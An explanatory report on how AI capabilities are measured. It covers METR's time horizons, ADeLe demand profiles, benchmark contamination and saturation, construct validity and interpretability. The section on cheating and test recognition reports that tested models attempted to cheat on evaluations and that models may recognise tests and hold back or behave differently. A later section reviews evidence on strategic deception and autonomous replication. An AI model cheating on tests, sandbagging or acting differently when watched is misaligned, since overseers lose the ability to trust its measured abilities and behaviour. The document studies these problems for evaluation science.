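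Under this simple rule, no strength can make up for a shortage elsewhere. To predict results more accurately, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and a system's past results, so it can learn how far one ability compensates for another. They compared it with assessors that use the text of the question, either through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or by fine-tuning a language model to predict success. The assessor trained on demand ratings predicted success better, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. Such predictions are harder to make but more useful, because people mostly want to know how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tested.

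The 15 models' knowledge scores depended mostly on their size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic, mathematics and, to the surprise of Zhou and colleagues, understanding other minds. A single index of "capability" would have given higher scores to both larger models and reasoning models without showing that they had improved at different things.

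ADeLe still relies on some theory. Its abilities come from a list that draws on human and animal psychology, though Zhou and colleagues leave out abilities they think reveal little about machines, such as working memory and processing speed. The Hendrycks framework gives each of those two a tenth of its total score. Any such list can also miss things that are hard only for machines. Finding the missing letter in "do_r" demands very little by scales written for human readers, yet GPT-4 failed at it. An assessor can learn that a model often fails on some combination of ratings, but it can't distinguish between two items with the same ratings.

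### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself might take much less or much more time than that.

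METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a logistic curve for each system. One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the length of the task doubles. This is the item response formula again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The difference is that the difficulty comes from a clock instead of from the results of other AI systems, so the scale has a unit that everyone understands.

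The idea has some empirical support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the measure, reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's explanation is that AI systems fail mostly because they have trouble carrying out long sequences of actions, and less often because they lack the skill for any single step.

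Claude Opus 4.5 can illustrate how the curve works. On METR's original set of tasks its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In minutes these are 289 and 27, which differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Success at 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

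β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41 per doubling

An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the curve puts Opus 4.5's chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 × 0.73)), or about 43%. This figure is an illustration calculated from two published numbers, not a METR result. It shows that the model can succeed on tasks longer than its horizon of almost five hours, and the model can also fail on shorter ones. On the same curve, Opus 4.5 would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes.

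METR's estimate of a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and one of his main objections was that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of these systems. He also noted that the tasks cover only software development. Both points are correct, though METR also publishes an 80% horizon. They count more against treating the horizon as a measure of general intelligence or readiness for work than against using it to compare models.

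### Are the steps equal?

The horizon grew by a factor of 5,400, from tasks of about two seconds for GPT-2 to tasks of about three hours for GPT-5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggests that one could call the tasks 5,400 times "harder". But whether doubling a task's length always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system is an empirical question.

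METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He estimated difficulty with item response theory and let its relation to human time follow a flexible curve, called a spline. The curve is close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task in this collection is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

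Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon, so a single horizon is a less reliable measure of ability there. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies near the end of the flat stretch, and a slightly less able model could have had a far shorter one. Fithian's estimates predict held-out successes and failures better than METR's straight line does. He would keep time horizons but publish them with plots showing how well human time matches difficulty.

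The human times are uncertain. METR averages the successful attempts, sometimes from only a few people, and estimates the time when nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time, which is how long it takes the best horizon to double, never changed by more than 10%.

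If METR's human times were all 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long as well. On a logarithmic scale, this adds the same constant to every horizon and doesn't change the slope. The trend can therefore be reliable even if the individual horizons aren't. But the trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. If METR recruited better programmers for the harder tasks, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and has asked METR for it.

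### At the top of the scale

A scale based on how long tasks take people can't measure further progress once models solve its longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, the larger collection was no longer enough. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

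In June, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. It did not consider any of them robust. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is well over a year of progress.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. A month's work is also harder to judge, because the goals may change along the way and colleagues may disagree about the result.

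The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR has tried to avoid this problem with a scale measured in money, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the AI achieves more, and with a larger one the person does. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%.

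This method counts partial progress instead of only passes and failures, and METR doesn't have to time people working for a month. But the figure for human effort comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain. The result also comes from a single contest, in which people had already done a lot of optimisation before the AI systems started.

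### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published an extensive revision by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On tasks that a computer can check, some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

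METR also included tasks that require judgement and would matter for automating AI research. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had already given Claude Opus 5.5 a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks it used to test the model before release.

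Newsroom America says that METR's employees considered none of the evaluation designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with its report that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models have evidently improved, but two verbal ratings are not enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

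These results are a stronger reason for caution about the time horizon than its wide confidence intervals are. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may not be apparent for months. All the tasks in METR's original collection were scored automatically, so it measured models mostly where this training works best. Agreement between different instruments made thermometers credible, and Epoch's index and METR's horizon do rise together. But most benchmarks in the index also have answers that are easy to check, so the two measures could share an error.

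Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and finds it hard to say what the horizon measures. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few require using a limited resource sparingly or penalize mistakes. Witkin is right that these differences limit what one can conclude about jobs, but they don't explain the trend, because the tasks in METR's original collection were equally artificial for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

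### Data from real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own employees give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these figures with benchmark results. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. From Epoch's index, one would expect horizons of roughly six hours at Google and nine at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as those Naam finds.

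Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, while someone who already works on it may need only a tenth of the time. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to 10, but dividing 41 and 33 by 10 still leaves a factor of three or four. The messiness of real work may account for the rest, or the figures of six and nine hours may be off. METR had not measured them. Naam derives them from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index, and applying it to newer models assumes that it still holds.

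Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph imply. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows signs of rapid progress. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

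A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% values lie far below the range of the data, so they are little better than guesses, and neither OpenAI nor Naam made this calculation. Still, it suggests that agents may have improved a lot on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The 50% figure is useful for judging whether an agent can sometimes do half a day's research, but someone who wants to leave it unsupervised would look at the 80% figure or a stricter one.

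METR gives every model the same tasks, but in Naam's evidence employees choose what to give their agents, and they may hand over harder work as the agents get better. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. The task lengths are also estimates, since nobody times a researcher on a task that an agent has done. On the other hand, the companies need these tasks done, and no one selected them for being easy to score.

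OpenAI says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original collection, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the difference means. When METR introduced its horizon measure in 2025, it did not claim that horizons carry over directly to work. It wrote that models at the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear what the trend implied for the real world.

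A scale based on task length leaves out the type of work, and agents' success rates varied widely by type in OpenAI's breakdown. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences in task length may explain this variation. But if it persists among tasks of equal length, a manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from a profile like ADeLe's than from any single horizon.

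## When does a test score show the ability it is named after?

OpenAI's agents may do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones because METR's tasks measure something narrower than people think. Psychologists had the same worry about tests of anxiety and intelligence, and in the 1950s they worked out what evidence could settle it.

### A network of predictions

The simplest way to check a test is to see whether it predicts something that matters. An employer who selects workers with a block puzzle only needs people who do well on the puzzle to also do well at the job. Another way is to define the full range of tasks one cares about and test a fair sample of them, as a spelling test does with words. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers attributes for which neither method is enough, because nobody accepts any single outcome or list of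 tasks as a full definition. The tester then has to find out which construct explains the scores.

In their example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone might take this as evidence that the test measures anxiety, but a critic could reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is (0.45), with how badly people think after painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition would be expected to. Together, these results make "anxiety" a reasonable name for what the test measures.

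The missing correlations are as informative as the others, but only because psychologists had a rough theory of anxiety that predicted which ones to expect. Cronbach and Meehl called a set of such predictions a nomological network. A score is supported as a measure of an ability when its correlations match the network's predictions. This support can eventually outweigh the evidence that first justified the test. Psychologists first trusted Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 they would have believed an IQ of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid.

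The psychologist Samuel Messick applied the idea to every use of a test. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the "interpretations and actions based on test scores". So a mathematics exam can be good evidence that a pupil understands fractions but poor evidence that they would make a good engineer. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1994) criticises the custom of treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate types that can substitute for each other, partly because it ignores the social consequences of using the scores.

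For AI systems, we lack most of the theory that would link abilities to each other and to test scores. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests whether a model knows facts about itself and its circumstances, and scores on it correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Because of this correlation, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, question whether the dataset measures situational awareness in particular. But a model that knows more about everything might well know more about itself too. Without a theory of how models acquire self-knowledge, we can't predict how strong the correlation should be, so the observed correlation could count for or against the test.

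Psychologists have often failed to meet their own standard. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers test these networks quantitatively, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### "This model reasons"

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, which its creators call useful for probing informal reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses it as a worked example. A developer whose model solves 95% of the problems might announce that the model can reason.

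One kind of evidence is the test's content. A GSM8K problem requires reading, several logical steps and some arithmetic, so a model can fail because it multiplied wrongly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring software to evaluate. They would also rate how much reading and how much logic each problem demands. Even with these changes, the test would cover only reasoning about quantities and wouldn't show whether the model can weigh conflicting testimony. The choice of problems can also narrow a test in less obvious ways. The AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict how a model will cope with awkward numbers.

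A model that reasons should also do well on other tests of reasoning, although training computation alone could make benchmark scores rise together. The ADeLe results are better evidence, because a single cause would not easily explain why reasoning models did better on logic while knowledge depended mostly on model size. Only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare their benchmark with others that test something similar.

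The developer also has to separate reasoning from memory. When researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, models scored significantly lower, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Such a drop doesn't mean the whole score came from memory. If our model gets 95% on the old problems and 85% on equally hard new ones, 85% is the better estimate of its ability.

Finally, the score should predict how well the model does real work, such as finding the mistake in a company's accounts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review use complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compare their test with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied when people treat success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning", and concluding that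 "this model reasons" requires an even larger inference.

### Seen answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs tests on its fixes. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 and stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that OpenAI's audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it examined. The Decoder reports that the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, rather than a random sample. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were therefore faulty.

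The audit also found contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID number.

The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original fix, a model that remembers it will pass, while one that writes a different but equally good one will fail. If all 82 faulty problems were like this, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, and a higher score would suggest memory rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

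OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July because about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. Over the previous eight months, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If no legitimate solution could pass a broken task, a model could legitimately score at most about 70%. So either many of the broken tasks were still passable, perhaps because their tests were too lenient, or some models passed for the wrong reasons, and the total score doesn't show which.

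Notes from the Circus cites a review of 55 studies that estimates contamination inflates scores by roughly 6% to 40%. The review also found that tools for detecting contamination in a model's pretraining data do little better than guessing. Writing new test items is more work, but it gives a clearer answer about contamination.

### When the top scores bunch together

A benchmark can be free of errors and leaks and still stop being useful because the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

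R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
S = e^(−R²)

SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. If the difference is small compared with SE, S is close to 1. The paper counts an S of 0.7 or more as high.

If the best model scores 93% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth best scores 88%, the usual formula gives a standard error (SE) of about 2 points and a saturation index (S) of about 0.003, which is very low. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. The 400 items then count as 20, the SE rises to about 9 points, and S rises to 0.75, which means the benchmark is classed as highly saturated.

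When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated, which depends heavily on the choice of formula. The index also measures only how close together the scores are, so a benchmark on which five models were stuck at 30% would look saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation.

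Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they had only four private ones, too few to settle whether keeping the questions private makes a test last longer, as benchmark designers often hope. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes the number of items.

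If every model passes a valid test, the models have probably mastered the task, so saturation isn't necessarily bad. The models may still differ greatly on harder tasks of the same kind, but the test can't measure those differences.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages of Russian legend.

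Mancoridis and colleagues start by asking why a short exam can test people's understanding at all. People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but they do so in only a few, and consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A keystone for people is a safe test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like ours. This is the assumption of measurement invariance again, applied to single concepts.

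One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one as instructed. They also got about 27% of the questions wrong when asked to recognise examples. The study reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing, which is wrong half the time.

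The models also contradicted themselves. Each produced an example or counterexample of a concept and later had to say which it was. On the same scale, the contradiction rate averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

These results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. They are weaker evidence that people don't show the same pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't give a group of people the same tasks. Students do sometimes recite definitions that they can't apply. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current failure rates may be quite different. The large gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o is also a reason to repeat the check for each new model.

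### Failures that the test causes

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from a harness that deleted its reasoning after every move.

Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, found an example of a misleading score in their own instrument, in which one AI model grades another on nine dimensions, including how well it uses tools. The tool-use scores collapsed in the part of the study where the researchers had deliberately withheld all tools, because the grader penalised models for not using tools they didn't have. The usual consistency check had not revealed the problem, because scores on the six tool-use questions agreed well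 enough to pass it (0.758, where the threshold is 0.70). Such agreement suggests that the questions measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what they measure.

Answer formats cause similar errors. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, such as computer-readable JSON. A model that reasons correctly on 90% of the items and gets the format right 80% of the time scores 72% if the two kinds of error are independent. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting the model try again.

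A test score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who wants a reliable assistant, while the 92% is more relevant to someone worried that the model could help with an attack, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

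Passing a test can also be misleading evidence of ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Running a do-nothing agent takes little effort, and the designers would have learned from it that an agent with no ability could score 38%.

### Cheating and recognising a test

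A model can also pass a test by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, though not necessarily on most tasks, according to Notes from the Circus. Cheating can have a large effect on a score. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending only on whether METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, left them out or counted them as successes. The institute warned that cheating can make a test overstate a model's abilities and, in the worst case, make the results worthless.

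How to count cheating depends on what the score is for. If an employer wants to know whether a model will do a job as instructed, cheating should count as a failure. But a score for what a model could do against a company's defences should include its skill at getting around restrictions.

Evaluation awareness can distort scores in the other direction. A model that recognises a test may hold back and seem less capable than it is, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. One study that Uuk and colleagues assessed reports that models can recognise when they are being evaluated. They rated its construct validity as insufficient, and one of their general concerns about such studies is that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it has memorised it. This concern weakens the claim that the model understands its situation, but if the model behaves differently when it recognises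 a benchmark, the score is still distorted. Behaviour alone may not reveal this change, so researchers also look for signs of recognition inside the model.

### What evaluation science has produced

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing should become a science with theories, testable hypotheses and instruments that improve over time. It draws three lessons from other fields: tests should measure what matters in actual use, the measures should keep being revised, and institutions should be funded to do the work. Car safety work, for example, first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe it later included pedestrians and cyclists. After COVID-19 vaccines were released, a system for reporting side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation, which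 led to new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

An AI developer could learn from use in the same way. If users keep misunderstanding correct code that a model wrote, the developer can start testing whether the code is easy to read. Money limits such work. In 2022, running HELM, a broad set of tests, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised processors.

Weidinger and colleagues give good evidence that these methods worked for cars and medicines, but using them for AI is still a proposal. They also advise testers to give up broad claims about "general intelligence" and measure performance on specific tasks. This would make scores much easier to validate, but would leave the question of AGI unanswered.

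Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem. They want people with different perspectives, not only engineers, to help debate what the concepts mean. The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that such debates are needed. Of the 445 articles it reviewed, 78.2% define what they measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested, so only about 41% of the articles use an agreed definition. Just over half of the articles give any evidence of validity, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

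The review has a measurement problem of its own, because when two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review does publish this figure, whereas Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents report no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Without that correction, agreement can look high even when grading is random, since two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

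Uuk and colleagues applied validity theory to the evidence on loss of control, by which they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated each study on three questions and settled differences by majority vote:

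- Does the study measure the property it claims to measure (construct validity)?
- Does it cover all the important parts of that property (content validity)?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment (external validity)?

The evidence was speculative if any answer was "insufficient". Otherwise, it was weak if most answers were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". METR's original study of time horizons, assessed as evidence of agency (the ability to act autonomously), got "proceed with caution" on all three questions.

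Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, which had the most evidence. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because one study supported it and another contradicted it. Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible", and the only study with strong evidence found that models lacked it. No study got a "reasonable" rating for external validity.

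"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, so a poor rating is no reason to think that a model is safe. The evidence covers models released up to mid-2025. For the most dangerous properties it may never become strong, because nobody can responsibly let a model try to escape under realistic conditions. The ratings also depend on judgement, and more generous scoring could move situational awareness from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate their scoring rules because there is no independent standard.

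Researchers have so far been better at finding faults in benchmarks than at showing that their proposed fixes work. None of these works tests whether benchmarks that follow the new recommendations better predict how well systems perform in real use than those that don't.

### Is prediction enough?

A sceptic could therefore say that validity theory adds little. If a score predicts how well a system will do its job, the buyer doesn't need to know which construct it measures. Cronbach and Meehl quote a similar argument from the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome it predicts. They accepted that a test can predict sweaty palms without any theory of anxiety, but replied that a counsellor usually has to make predictions about new situations, for which nobody has measured the correlation between scores and outcomes.

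Developers often test customer-service agents with simulated customers, played by another language model. Caban describes a study that compared such simulations with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

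Suppose a shop's agent succeeds with simulated customers on 80% of moderate requests and 40% of hard ones. With real customers, the figures are 72% and 48%. If the shop gets equal numbers of each kind of request, the simulation predicts a success rate of 60%, and the real rate is also 60% because the two errors cancel out. By the sceptic's standard, the test is perfect. Then the shop improves its website so that customers can solve many of the hard problems themselves, and 90% of the remaining requests are moderate. The simulation now predicts 76%, but the real rate is just under 70% because the errors no longer cancel out.

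The sceptic can answer that the shop should measure again, which is good advice when failures do little harm and show up quickly. The shop could also check the predictions for hard and moderate requests separately, so that it would notice the errors before the mix changed. But requests differ in many other ways, such as the customer's dialect, which also affected success in the study. The shop can't check every way of dividing requests, so it needs some idea of what the score depends on, and testing that idea is construct validation.

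Measuring again is not always possible. Someone who says a system has general intelligence is predicting how it will do in jobs and situations nobody has tried yet, so there is no record of successful predictions to rely on.

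## What can interpretability add to behavioural tests?

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might let testers see what method an AI system uses, which would be evidence of how it will perform in situations no one has tried. A teacher can similarly look at a pupil's working to judge how the pupil will cope with sums that aren't on the exam. If the pupil has learned to carry digits, new sums will be no harder than old ones, but memorised answers won't help with them.

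Anyone with a copy of a model can record every number it computes, change any of them and run it again. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because there are billions of them and none is labelled.

### What each tool can prove

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer to predict the next token. Researchers want to know what information an activation carries and how the model uses it.

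The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To build a probe that distinguishes Spanish from French, a researcher records the model's activations on passages in each language and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two. If the sum also separates new passages, the activations contain information about which language the passage is in.

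A model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish. Using their own method, they could read the word "Spanish" from its activations whatever the task was. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the replacement did not affect how it continued the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish.

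Probes find only what researchers thought to look for, a limitation that sparse autoencoders avoid. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature, for example "Golden Gate Bridge", after looking at the texts that activate it. The name is a guess based on the examples they checked, so a feature named "arithmetic" might also respond to dates.

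*Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show how features affected one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The graph describes this approximate replacement, so the original model may work differently.

Interventions can test such a path in the original model. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues read it from the model's middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This is much better evidence than some other wrong answer would be, because damaging a model almost anywhere can produce wrong answers, but rarely the one that is correct for an ant. The experiment still shows only that this part of the model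 is a cause of this answer. Other parts may contribute too, and a large enough change can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

### General methods and remembered answers

Addition is a good case for studying whether a network has learned a method or memorised answers, because everybody agrees on the right answers. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) recounts how Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers return to zero at a limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 10, for example, 5 + 7 = 2. The network had learned to turn numbers into rotations. If each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, 5 is 180 degrees and 7 is 252. They add up to 432 degrees, which is a full circle plus 72 degrees, the rotation for 2. A network that works this way doesn't need to have seen a particular sum before to answer it.

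In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers as a helix, which goes round like a clock hand but also moves forward, so it can record a number's size as well as its last digit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths.

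1. Features on the first path respond to the approximate size of the numbers. They combine something near 36 with something near 60 and arrive at a total of about 92.
2. Features on the second path respond to the last digits. One of them is specific to a 6 and a 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

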